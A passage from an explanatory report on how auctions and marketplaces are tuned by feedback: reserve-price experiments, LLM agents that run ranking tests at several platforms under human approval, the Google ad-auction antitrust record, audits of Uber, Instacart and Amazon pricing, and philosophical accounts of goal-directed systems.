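where the 0.9 makes later money count for slightly less. With one bidder left, the best the company can do is $25 a sale, which is worth $250 in total on this reckoning. Keeping the reserve at $50 while two bidders remain is worth about $338, and keeping it at $30 is worth about $366. So the second algorithm chooses the lower reserve. The same recipe applies to search advertising, where the state might include the keyword, the hour and the number of active advertisers, and the action might be a reserve for each keyword.

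*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning model that ranks videos on YouTube. The state covers the user and the candidate videos, the action is the order of the videos, and the reward combines several signals from the user's session. The company ultimately cares about long-term satisfaction, but that is slow and hard to measure, so the reward is a stand-in for it.

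A working feedback loop can need a lot of machinery. The shopping platform Shopee ranks products and advertisements with a formula that has seven adjustable weights. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software called Sortify that resets those weights about every four hours. In each round, some users see rankings made with the latest weights for three and a half hours, while a control group sees the usual rankings. The software then compares the measured results with its predictions and corrects a fifth of the error in its prediction formula. At that rate, an error takes 14 rounds to shrink to a twentieth of its original size.

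Sortify also has limits, such as a maximum fall of 5 per cent in the order side of the ranking. When a round breaks a limit, the software raises the penalty for breaking it, and when rounds stay within the limit, it lowers the penalty in steps about a third as large. A large language model reviews the last 20 rounds and can adjust both the predictions and the penalties within fixed bounds. Finally, a search program tries 5,000 combinations of weights on stored data and puts the best one live before the next round begins.

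In one country, the value of sales under the system's rankings rose from 3.6 per cent below the control group's to 9.2 per cent above it within seven rounds. Cheng and colleagues warn that the 9.2 per cent figure comes from a quiet early-morning period and needs checking at a busier time. The measure of what advertisers got for their money was below the control group's in five of the six rounds with results. The weight given to orders in ranking advertisements swung between about 2 and 9, because raising it helped the ads but hurt the ordinary listings, and it was then lowered in the next round.

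### How the loop can learn the wrong thing

Random assignment protects a test from coincidences such as the weather, but it gives less protection when the two groups affect each other. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, by Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, finds such a case in auctions where each bidder has a different reserve. An "eager" auction removes everyone who bid below their own reserve, then sells to the highest remaining bidder. A "lazy" auction picks the highest bidder first and sells only if that bidder meets their own reserve. If three bidders offer 7, 5 and 3 against reserves of 8, 1 and 2, the lazy auction sells nothing, while the eager one sells to the second bidder for 3.

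Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii prove that a naive A/B test of eager reserves always shows a fall in revenue, even if the reserves are correct. Lazy reserves don't have this problem. In one example of how the problem can arise, Ann and Bob compete in every auction. Ann bids $7 and Bob $5 in half of the auctions, and the bids are reversed in the other half. The seller is considering a $6 reserve for each of them and tries it on Ann first.

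| Reserves in force | Average revenue, eager | Average revenue, lazy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 for Ann only | $3.00 | $5.50 |
| $6 for Ann and Bob | $6.00 | $6.00 |

In the eager auction, Ann's reserve removes her whenever she bids $5, and Bob then wins and pays nothing because he has no rival and no reserve. Testing Ann's reserve alone therefore makes a good policy look very bad. The seller would measure the policy correctly by testing both reserves in the same auctions. This problem matters more because eager reserves are often the better choice. If bidders' values are independent, the best eager reserves earn at least as much as the best lazy ones.

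Sellers on a platform interfere with one another in a similar way. Suppose a holiday-rental site has 200 similar flats in one town and gets 100 bookings a week. It cuts its fee on a random half of the flats. Guests switch to the cheaper flats, which get 62 bookings while the others get 42, so the lower fee appears to raise bookings by almost half. But total bookings rise by only four, because most of those guests would have booked something in the town anyway. If the site cut the fee on every flat, guests would have no cheaper flats to switch to, and bookings might rise by about 8 per cent.

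A test of a higher fee would be biased in the opposite direction, making the increase look more damaging than it would be if every flat paid it. Holtz and co-authors examined this bias in fee experiments at Airbnb. The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups of competing listings, for example by town, so that few guests choose between flats with different fees. That leaves far fewer units to compare, so the results are noisier. A reserve-price test could have the same problem if advertisers need a minimum number of impressions, since an advertiser shut out of the auctions with a reserve could buy more impressions in the auctions without one.

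A bidder may also mislead the loop on purpose. The council's dealer in the previous section gained by bidding low when his bids set the next reserve. A dealer can do this to the bandit algorithm too, even though it uses only revenue and not individual bids. Suppose he wants one bicycle a week, values each at $80, and is the only serious bidder. If he pays $50, the algorithm learns that $50 works. If he refuses to buy at $50 and again at $40, it records two weeks of failure and drops to $30. Holding out costs him the $30 and $40 he would have gained, but then saves him $20 a week, so he is ahead after four more bicycles. A dealer who is leaving town next week would do better to pay the $50, so the algorithm learns more accurately from bidders who don't expect to return.

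*A Field Guide* mentions this kind of behaviour in online advertising and cites 2013 work by Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed on buyers who adapt to influence what the seller learns. Yahoo! knew about the problem when it set its reserves from past bids, but ignored it, reasoning that the effect becomes small when there are enough bidders. But the largest percentage gains in its experiment came from keywords with few advertisers, where one bidder's choices have the most influence on the estimate. The comparison ended 30 days after the new prices took full effect, and advertisers may have needed longer to work out how their bids affected the reserves. According to *A Field Guide*, short studies measure the immediate benefit of a reserve price, and only long ones can measure how bidders adapt to it.

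A platform that runs many tests can mistake luck for improvement. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem at the Chinese games company NetEase and calls it the "KEEP ratchet". When a system tests 20 changes to a ranking model that have no effect, measurement error makes some score a little above the truth and others a little below it. If the system keeps each change that beats the last accepted score, and makes that score the new standard, the accepted scores can only go up. With a typical error of 1 per cent, the recorded gain after 20 trials will average nearly 2 per cent, all of it due to luck. Every later trial then builds on code that contains the useless changes. The paper calls for stricter evidence before a system changes its own baseline, and for fixed rules for deciding what counts, which the language model cannot override.

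### When AI agents run the experiments

At several large platforms, software built on language models now does much of the tuning work that engineers used to do. It reads old experiments, suggests a change, writes the code, trains a new version of the ranking model and analyses the results. The companies differ in how much they leave to the software. They report on their own systems, mostly using their own metrics.

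| System | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| *MLE Agents* (search ranking) | Runs machine-learning experiments on the ranking model | Design the objective, redirect the search, review the final model and control the online experiment |
| A-MLE (Meta, advertisement ranking) | Goes from an idea to a written proposal | Approve, amend or stop the work at the end of every stage |
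| AutoLR (NetEase, game-community feeds) | Goes from research to testing on stored data, and packages the promising candidates | Choose which candidates enter live A/B tests, and approve full launch |
| Sortify (Shopee, product ranking) | Resets live ranking weights every four hours | Set objectives and limits, choose which weights to freeze, order a longer test and approve full launch |
| A/B Agent (Kuaishou, short-video shopping) | Writes strategies, reads live A/B results and sets the next round | Screen for risks to the system before a strategy goes live |
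| Self-Evolving Recommendation System (YouTube) | Proposes and trains changes, picks some for live tests and ends weak tests | Supply the metrics, their order of importance and the guardrails |

The systems near the top of the table mainly speed up proposing changes. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, say that one attempt to improve a Meta model takes a senior engineer days to weeks, so most models rarely get attention. Their best result, measured on stored data, was a 2.56 per cent reduction in prediction error on an experimental model. Better predictions don't always bring in more sales. In one of Sortify's rounds, the offline score rose by 18.2 per cent while the value of sales fell by 3.6 per cent.

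*MLE Agents* (2026) reports a live result, a 0.23 per cent rise in search volume. At NetEase, the software completed 1,586 evaluations over several months, and nine launches of changes picked by engineers showed gains in live use. Because people chose those nine, the figures are better evidence of how quickly the software can test ideas than of how good the ideas are.

Sortify's makers call it fully autonomous, which is accurate within its four-hour cycle, but people made the larger decisions. In Shopee's second country, sales fell by 2.4 per cent on average over the first 11 rounds, and the system restarted with a narrower range of weights to search. Only one of the next 12 rounds raised both sales and advertising revenue. People froze the weights from that round and tested them for seven days on 10 per cent of users. This fresh test was essential because, as with the ratchet, luck can make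 the best of 12 noisy rounds look better than it is. Sales per user rose by 4.15 per cent and advertising revenue by 3.58 per cent in the test, and people then approved a full launch.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, went further and let the software judge the benefits. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each live experiment by adding up the gains on core metrics and subtracting a penalty for any loss on the guardrails, while gains on the guardrails add nothing to the score. If a strategy does well, the software adjusts the strategy's numbers and tries again. If the strategy stops improving or harms a guardrail, the software searches the records of past experiments for a different one. People check the strategies for risks to the system but do not edit them or weigh their benefits.

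Over eight days the software tested five strategies, each on 10 per cent of live traffic, and the last raised the value of sales by 4.8 per cent. Human experts had achieved a 2.7 per cent rise after ten rounds over 14 days. The software's lead is uncertain because the plausible ranges overlap considerably, from 2.4 to 7.3 per cent for the software and from slightly below zero to 5.6 per cent for the experts. The software's strategy also did worse than the experts' on some secondary measures, raising the number of orders by 1.1 per cent compared with 2.3 per cent. All four guardrail measures moved in the right direction, but by amounts too small to distinguish from no change.

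YouTube's system divides the work between two agents. One runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results on stored data. The other runs once a day, ranks the candidates, sends the most promising to live tests and decides when to end the others. Wang and colleagues report that several changes found by the system have launched. One part of the software can rewrite the reward on which the ranking model trains, so the system can change more than numerical settings. For example, if it finds that people watch shared videos for longer, it might write a new reward that takes sharing into account.

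That gives the software some control over what the ranking model learns to optimize. But the daily agent's instructions list the live metrics in order of importance and set the guardrails, and the agent judges a rewritten reward by how well it performs on that list. The other systems also start from an objective that somebody else chose. Meta's software receives a model, an objective and a computing budget at the start of each session, and NetEase's receives a business objective and a fixed method of evaluation. Even at Kuaishou, where people do not judge the benefits of a strategy, the software starts from a request that specifies the goal and the guardrails.

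## What do court records and audits show about tuning in practice?

Most accounts of tuning come from the companies that do it, which choose what to publish. A lawsuit can bring out emails, test results and sworn testimony that a company would rather keep private. The fullest record so far concerns Google, which the U.S. Department of Justice and nearly every state sued in late 2020. Judge Amit Mehta heard nine weeks of evidence. He held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had broken antitrust law by maintaining monopolies in general search and in search text ads, the short written advertisements on a results page.

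The case was mainly about contracts. In 2021, Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion to make it the default search engine on their products. The auctions were evidence of monopoly power, because a seller with strong rivals expects to lose customers when it raises prices. Judge Mehta found that Google had charged more for text ads than a competitive market would have allowed, but he also held that it had no monopoly in the wider market for search advertising. Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages, so some of what staff said to each other is missing from the record, but he declined to penalise the company for this.

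### Three pricing knobs

The opinion uses the term "pricing knobs" for settings that let Google change what advertisers pay even when no advertiser changes its bid. Google runs an auction each time someone searches and, like Yahoo!, ranks the ads by a score based on bid and predicted quality. The winner pays roughly the lowest bid that would have kept it in first place.

Suppose a shoe shop bids $3 a click and has a quality of 10, so its score is 30. A rival bids $2 and has a quality of 4, so its score is 8. The shop pays 80 cents a click, the lowest bid that would match the rival's score.

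A setting called squashing narrows the difference in predicted quality between competing ads. This brings the runner-up's score closer to the winner's, so the winner has to pay more to stay ahead.

| Rival's quality after squashing | Rival's score | Shoe shop pays per click |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no squashing) | 8 | $0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | $1.00 |
| 6 | 12 | $1.20 |

The shop still wins in every row, and neither advertiser has changed its bid. Crediting the rival with one more point of quality raises the shop's price per click by 25 per cent.

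Format pricing is how Google charges for extras on an ad, such as a phone number or links to particular pages of the advertiser's site, which take up more room and attract more clicks. Suppose a plain ad gets 100 clicks at $1 each, and adding links brings in another 20. If Google charged the same price for every click, the advertiser would pay $120. If it charged $2 for each extra click, the advertiser would pay $140, or about $1.17 a click on average. Google can therefore raise the average price by charging more for the extras, without changing the rest of the auction.

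The randomised generalized second-price auction sometimes swaps the top two ads when their scores are close. Suppose three advertisers have equal quality and bid $3, $2 and $1. Normally the first pays $2 and the second pays $1. If the operator swaps the top two in a third of auctions whenever the second score is at least 80 per cent of the first, the second advertiser has a reason to bid $2.40, because that would put it on top some of the time. If it does, the first advertiser's price rises from $2 to $2.40 in the auctions without a swap. The first advertiser then has a reason to bid more than $3, so that its rival is no longer close enough to be swapped. Random swapping therefore works by changing the bids, whereas squashing raises the price even if the bids stay the same.

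The figures in these examples are invented, but in each one someone has to choose a number: how far to squash, what to charge for the extra clicks, or how close is close enough for a swap. Google's staff chose the real numbers, and its software applied them in each auction.

### Price rises that looked like noise

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google used the knobs to raise prices by about 5 to 15 per cent at a time. Google's A/B tests on part of its traffic showed that increases of this size would be profitable even after some advertisers cut back. Repeated increases compound, so four increases of 10 per cent would raise a price by 46 per cent.

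Google's advertising revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021. That growth is weak evidence about the effect of tuning, because the number of searches also rose. The experiments are better evidence because they compare the old and new settings directly.

Judge Mehta's 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, repeats his earlier finding that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the ordinary fluctuations, or "noise", of an auction. He called this practice intentional. His 2024 opinion had concluded that the law did not require a finding on whether Google intended to harm competition, so "intentional" refers only to how Google raised prices.

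Small price increases are hard for an advertiser to detect. Suppose an advertiser's average price per click typically varies by 15 per cent from week to week, and Google raises it by 5 per cent. By a rough calculation, the advertiser would need about 140 weeks of prices from before the change and another 140 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard. Google can find out much sooner by running both settings at the same time on a very large number of auctions. Even an advertiser who detected a rise would not know whether Google had changed a setting or a competitor had started bidding more.

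Jerry Dischler, then the executive in charge of Google's advertising products, testified that changes to the auction had raised prices by as much as 5 per cent for the typical advertiser, and perhaps by 10 per cent on some searches. He said Google tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes. He also testified that his team had looked for auction changes to help meet revenue targets, and government lawyers questioned him about emails from 2019 in which he worried about falling short of what investors expected. His testimony is evidence that a revenue forecast could lead people to look for a new setting. It does not establish that every change had that purpose, since the same team also tests changes meant to show more useful ads.

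Rivals did little to hold prices down. In its 2024 opinion, the court found that Google set its text-ad prices without considering what rivals charged, and that the only apparent limits on its pricing were the risk of an outcry from advertisers and bad publicity. It also found, and repeated in the remedies opinion, that advertisers largely divide their spending among search engines according to market share. This way of budgeting does not shift money away from a search engine that becomes slightly more expensive.

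Google also changed who took part in each auction. Before 2014, advertisers could choose to appear only for searches that matched their keyword exactly or with minor grammatical variations. A florist could bid on "wedding flowers" and stay out of the auction for "bridal bouquets". Google then removed that choice, which put more advertisers into each auction, an effect the court calls "thickening". This raised prices, as auction theory predicts when more bidders join and as the bicycle example showed. Google later cut back the reports that told advertisers which searches had triggered their ads. Judge Mehta treated both changes as signs that Google could make its product worse for advertisers without fear of losing them.

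People decided which changes to launch, and Dischler testified that only a fraction of the experiments on ads led to launches. The number of changes is hard to determine, partly because the witnesses disagreed about what to count. Google's vice-president for search ads testified that reporting every change to the text-ads auction could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Google was then arguing against a reporting duty, so its witness had a reason to stress the burden, but even a much smaller number would mean several changes a week.

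### The duty to report changes

The Justice Department and the states asked Judge Mehta to require Google to submit a monthly report of every change to its text-ads auction and identify those it considered material. Google objected that this would be a heavy burden, might expose trade secrets, and would let the plaintiffs alone decide whether a public notice was good enough.

In September 2025 he accepted the idea but narrowed it. In the remedies opinion, he told the plaintiffs and a Technical Committee of outside experts to work out which changes Google must report, focusing on "ad launches" or other changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage. He reasoned that advertisers already adapt their bids when they learn of an auction change, so better information would help them spend more sensibly. It would also stop Google from making pricing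 changes "in darkness".

He refused the plaintiffs' other requests to give advertisers more information and control. Google does not have to bring back exact matching, because it had ended it more than ten years earlier and the plaintiffs had little evidence that advertisers still needed the option. It also does not have to give advertisers data on each ad. The plaintiffs had not shown that either measure would increase competition.

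The choice of percentage will affect how much Google can raise prices without reporting it. If the threshold were 5 per cent and applied to all changes, Google could make three unreported increases of 4 per cent, raising prices by about 12.5 per cent in total. If the rule covered every launch, Google would have to report all three. The opinion's wording allows either rule. Whether a change meets the threshold also depends on the rise Google anticipates, so the committee can check this properly only if it can see the test results behind Google's estimate.

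The binding order is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which followed in December. The court's accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that a court exercises its power through its judgment, and that opinions only give the reasons. Under the judgment, Google must periodically send the plaintiffs and the committee a report of the auction changes that meet the agreed criteria. For each change, Google must either supply the public notice or explain why advertisers don't need one. The plaintiffs can challenge any notice they think inadequate.

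Google need not report experiments, but it must disclose any auction change that results from one. Without this exemption, a company that tests constantly would have to report constantly. But advertisers in a test can pay a higher price without notice for as long as the test lasts. The judgment describes experiments as generally running on "some fraction" of the traffic and sets no maximum size or length for them.

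The reporting system was far from working in the spring of 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, says that the committee's first three members had become fully engaged only on 30 March. They had nominated the other two members, but the court had not yet appointed them. The plaintiffs still had to propose the reporting rules. They expected the committee to ask for access to the auction's algorithms, so they considered it "imperative" to finish a source-code agreement that Google had first drafted in mid-April. Judge Mehta had expected the committee to need one year of the judgment's six to get started.

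On 30 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that the judge had told the parties he was concerned about how long the remedies were taking to prepare. Google has complained that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Google appealed the search monopoly ruling in January 2026 and asked for it to be paused during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). Google argues that it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the search engine that was best for their users, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February. They want the appeals court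 to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit will hear oral argument in the appeal in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The dispute over default contracts will probably take up most of the hearing, but the outcome also matters for the auctions, because the reporting duty would lose its legal basis if the judges threw out the monopoly finding.

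### Uber: an audit by drivers

Nobody outside Uber has a record like Google's to work from. Researchers at the University of Oxford worked with union organisers and drivers, who obtained their own trip records from Uber under data-protection law. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to study 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK in 2023.

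Under the old system, a driver's pay depended mainly on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed share of the fare. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the fare and the driver's pay for each trip, and the two need not move together. The audit found that Uber's median share rose from 25 to 29 per cent, which on a £20 fare would cut the driver's pay from £15 to £14.20. The share also began to vary widely, and on some trips it was more than half the fare. Drivers earned less per hour, waited longer between jobs and found their pay harder to predict. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

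The audit is good evidence of what happened to these drivers, but weaker evidence that the new pricing caused all of it. It compares two periods, and the number of drivers and the demand for rides may also have changed between them. Unlike Yahoo!'s reserve-price experiment, it had no control group. People at Uber decided to introduce dynamic pricing, and software then set prices trip by trip, but the trip records and other outside evidence don't show which metric the software was optimizing.

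### Instacart: one shop, five prices for eggs

An outside audit can avoid changing conditions by having many people look at the same moment. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, the Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published such an audit of Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company. They asked 437 volunteers in four cities to put the same items from the same shops into their online baskets at the same time.

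About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. For these, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. At one Safeway supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the volunteer. The volunteers looked at the same time, so the differences could not be due to the price changing over time.

The pattern fits an A/B test with several versions, and Instacart confirmed that tests were taking place. In 2022 it had bought Eversight, a company whose software runs pricing experiments for retailers. Instacart said that a small number of retailers ran the tests, which were short and random and did not use shoppers' personal data. The audit could establish that prices differed, but with a few hundred shoppers it had little power to test whether the differences were random. Eversight promoted its tests as a way to help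 retailers increase sales and profit margins. The audit did not show how the retailers weighed sales against margins, or how much of that choice they left to the software.

Later that month, after a public outcry, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests. The court in the Google case had described the same kind of pressure as the only apparent limit on the price of text ads. Once Instacart shoppers could compare their prices, this pressure took effect within two weeks.

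### Amazon: an allegation about rivals' software

The least settled of these cases concerns a tool that Amazon called Project Nessie. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. The account below is their allegation.

Many online shops use software that copies Amazon's prices. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted which price increases other shops would match, and Amazon then made those increases and kept its prices high once the others had followed. Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a kettle for $20. If Amazon raises its price to $22 and the rival's software copies the change, shoppers who compare the two find no cheaper kettle, and Amazon earns $2 more on each one it sells. If the rival stays at $20, Amazon loses sales to it.

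The tool set prices for Amazon's own goods, and the FTC says the aim was profit. The agency alleges that the tool brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit, and that in April 2018 alone it priced more than eight million items that customers bought, worth nearly $194 million in total. At that volume, software must have made most of the individual pricing decisions.

The complaint alleges that people at Amazon decided when to run Nessie. It says the company switched the tool on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and paused it during busy periods such as the holiday season, when Amazon expected more outside attention. It also quotes an executive who asked in 2022 about using the tool again.

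Amazon describes Nessie's purpose quite differently. A spokesman said that it was meant to stop the company's price-matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, that it ran for a few years on some products, and that Amazon scrapped it because it did not work as intended. In both accounts, Amazon built a pricing tool and later stopped using it. The price record alone cannot show what the tool was for, because a program that keeps prices from falling too far and one that pushes them up may both choose $22 for the kettle.

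## Does adjusting to feedback make a marketplace goal-directed?

Observers could not tell from Amazon's prices alone what the company had built Project Nessie to do. When a machine's workings can't be inspected, one long-standing approach is to infer its goal from how it corrects itself. By that standard a tuned marketplace has a goal, because a fall in revenue leads to a change in its settings. A thermostat would then have one too, and so perhaps would the price in a clock auction. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether correction by feedback is enough to make something goal-directed.

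### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how this work led to a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. That essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.

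In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argue that only some machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but its owner can fire it at random. In a target-seeking torpedo, however, reaching a goal is part of how the machine works. The difference is negative feedback, which they define as control by the margin of error between the object's position and the goal. If the torpedo drifts to the left of the ship, that error makes it turn right.

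A fixed auction resembles the gun because the council set the reserve once, using what it knew about bidders, and no result of a sale can change it afterwards. The company that sells bicycles for several hundred councils does better on this test, because it lowers a $50 reserve after a bad week.

Still, unlike a torpedo, the company's loop can't measure how far it is from its target, because the company doesn't know the highest revenue it could earn. An A/B test shows only which of two reserves earns more. The company's guardrail fits the 1943 definition better. If four in five bicycles must sell and only three in four do, the shortfall is a margin of error in the sense that Rosenblueth and his co-authors intended.

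Suppose a program maintains this guardrail automatically. Each week it compares the share of bicycles sold with the 80 per cent target and moves the reserve up or down in proportion to the difference. A cautious version moves the reserve by 50 cents for each percentage point of difference, and a hasty version moves it by $1.50. The table uses long-run averages and again assumes two bidders per sale, neither willing to pay more than $60.

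| Week | Cautious program's reserve | Sold | Hasty program's reserve | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | 75% | $30.00 | 75% |
| 2 | $27.50 | 79% | $22.50 | 86% |
| 3 | $27.00 | 80% | $31.41 | 73% |
| 4 | $26.87 | 80% | $20.31 | 89% |
| 5 | $26.84 | 80% | $33.12 | 70% |

The hasty program overcorrects each error, which makes the next one bigger. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same fault in a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too sharply and finally misses. They compare the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient brings a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

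### Persistence under disturbance

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of a goal in the whole pattern of a system's behaviour. As Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) summarises it, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A stock example is mammals' blood, which stays close to 90 per cent water. After a long drink or a hot day, the kidneys change how fast they remove water, and the muscles change how fast they release it.

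The bicycle company shows both signs. By testing $10 changes to its reserve, it reaches $30 whether it starts at $50 or $10. When the cheap shops opened and threatened its revenue, it compensated. This worked only within limits, since a bandit algorithm that never explores can get stuck at $30. The council's auction, with its $50 reserve, does none of this.

Nagel also considered two accounts of goal-directed behaviour, one modelled on human intentions and one that looks for a program inside the system. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* reports that he found the first hard to apply to plants and protozoa. The review agrees with his criticism of the second, because people call behaviour goal-directed without being able to examine any program behind it. Most advertisers on Google likewise cannot examine the program behind its ad auctions.

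But an account that needs only outward behaviour counts many systems as goal-directed. In a clock auction for one radio licence, the price stops at about the same place whether it opens at $5 million or $6 million, and it stops lower if the firms' values fall. The auction is therefore plastic and persistent in reaching the point where demand no longer exceeds supply, although the price can only go up, so the auction fails to reach that point if the opening price is too high. A marble in a bowl also qualifies. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble reaches the bottom from any side and returns when pushed, and nobody thinks it has a goal. Commodity prices that settle where supply meets demand behave much like the marble. Nagel accepted that if every system tending to an equilibrium counted as goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

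He therefore added the condition that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When an engineer disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Likewise, if someone disconnects the tuned marketplace's tuner, low revenue no longer changes the reserve.

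Bedau answers that one can smash the bowl. After that, nothing balances a push on the marble either, so the marble and its bowl still pass the test. He also rejects the idea that human interest makes the difference, because caring whether a marble returns to the bottom doesn't give the marble a goal. He traces the repeated failures to the attempt to define goals without reference to value. His argument means that persistence alone can't distinguish the bicycle company from the marble, though it doesn't imply that the two are equivalent.

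### Naming the goal, and missing it

Taylor (1950), one of the first critics of the 1943 essay, attacked it on other grounds. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* notes that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. On that definition, a fixed auction behaves every time a bidder changes his mind. Taylor's more serious objection was that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, the cautious program keeps sales at 80 per cent, brings the reserve to about $27 and supplies the scrap merchant with a fifth of the bicycles. An observer calls the sales rate the goal because he knows that the councils asked for it.

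Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical senses and controls replaced the driver. Likewise, if we look only at the pattern of resets in a marketplace, it doesn't matter whether an analyst or a program resets the reserve.

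Their reply only partly answers Taylor's objection about naming the goal. If the shops closed and values returned to $100, the cautious program would raise the reserve to about $45 to keep sales at 80 per cent. An observer could therefore rule out a $27 reserve as its goal without asking the councils. But selling four-fifths of the bicycles and scrapping one-fifth are the same outcome, so no disturbance can show which of the two is the goal. To choose between them, an observer has to know that people wanted the sales and merely put up with the scrap.

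The designer's intentions can't simply fill the gap either. As Tugby explains, theorists in Nagel's tradition wanted to explain goals without using the idea of a goal, and an intention already contains one. A machine may also do something its designer did not intend. For example, a weapon may be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer did not mean it to. Similarly, suppose the company wants to earn more for the councils but scores its tuner on the average price of the bicycles sold. The tuner would push the reserve towards $59, where only one bicycle in thirty sells.

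Another objection, from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, is that things often pursue goals they never reach. The hasty program never settles at 80 per cent, so a theory that infers goals from past successes can't identify the program's goal. Dropping the requirement of success creates a worse problem, because failure is compatible with any number of goals. Scheffler's example was a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching is as consistent with being after a bird as with being after a mouse.

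We can reply by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. The hasty program raises the reserve whenever sales are above 80 per cent and lowers it whenever they are below, which shows that 80 per cent is its target even though sales never stay there. The same kind of question would help with Nessie, because a tool built only to stop prices sliding should leave a price alone when no rival is cutting, whereas a tool built to push prices up should act then too.

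Tugby thinks this reply is harder to make precise than it looks, because the most obvious formulas either run into counterexamples or become empty. He compares the problem to defining a disposition, such as the fragility of a glass that never breaks, by listing what would happen if someone dropped the glass. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that such lists can't replace. An engineer can leave that question open and still use the central idea, that a system's goal shows in what it would do if things were different.

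### Would the settings change if the world worked differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn that idea into a test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any plug, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. This sense of "agent" doesn't require a mind.

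Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9, plus 0.25 × 0.1 for the times it slips left and the cheese is there). If it chooses left, it gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the opposite way.

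The test depends on the difference between changing one event and changing how the world works. If a storm keeps one bidder at home on a Tuesday, one bicycle sells for less, but bidders in general will still pay what they did before, so the reserve shouldn't move. The opening of the cheap shops changes what every later bidder will pay. Kenton and colleagues call the storm an intervention on an object-level variable and the opening of the shops an intervention on a mechanism. Only a response to an intervention on a mechanism counts as a change of policy.

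The system also needs time to respond. In the mouse example, the experimenter applies the change to every trial, lets the mouse learn from earlier trials, and records its policy only once learning has settled. Complete precision would take infinitely many trials. An observer who looked at the bandit algorithm in week 6 would find it back at the old $50 reserve and might wrongly conclude that it couldn't adapt.

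The table applies the test to the fall in bidders' top value from $100 to $60.

| What one counts as the system | What happens to the reserve | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The council's auction rules | Stays at $50 | Fails |
| The rules, together with officials who learn of the shops before choosing | They choose $30 | Passes |
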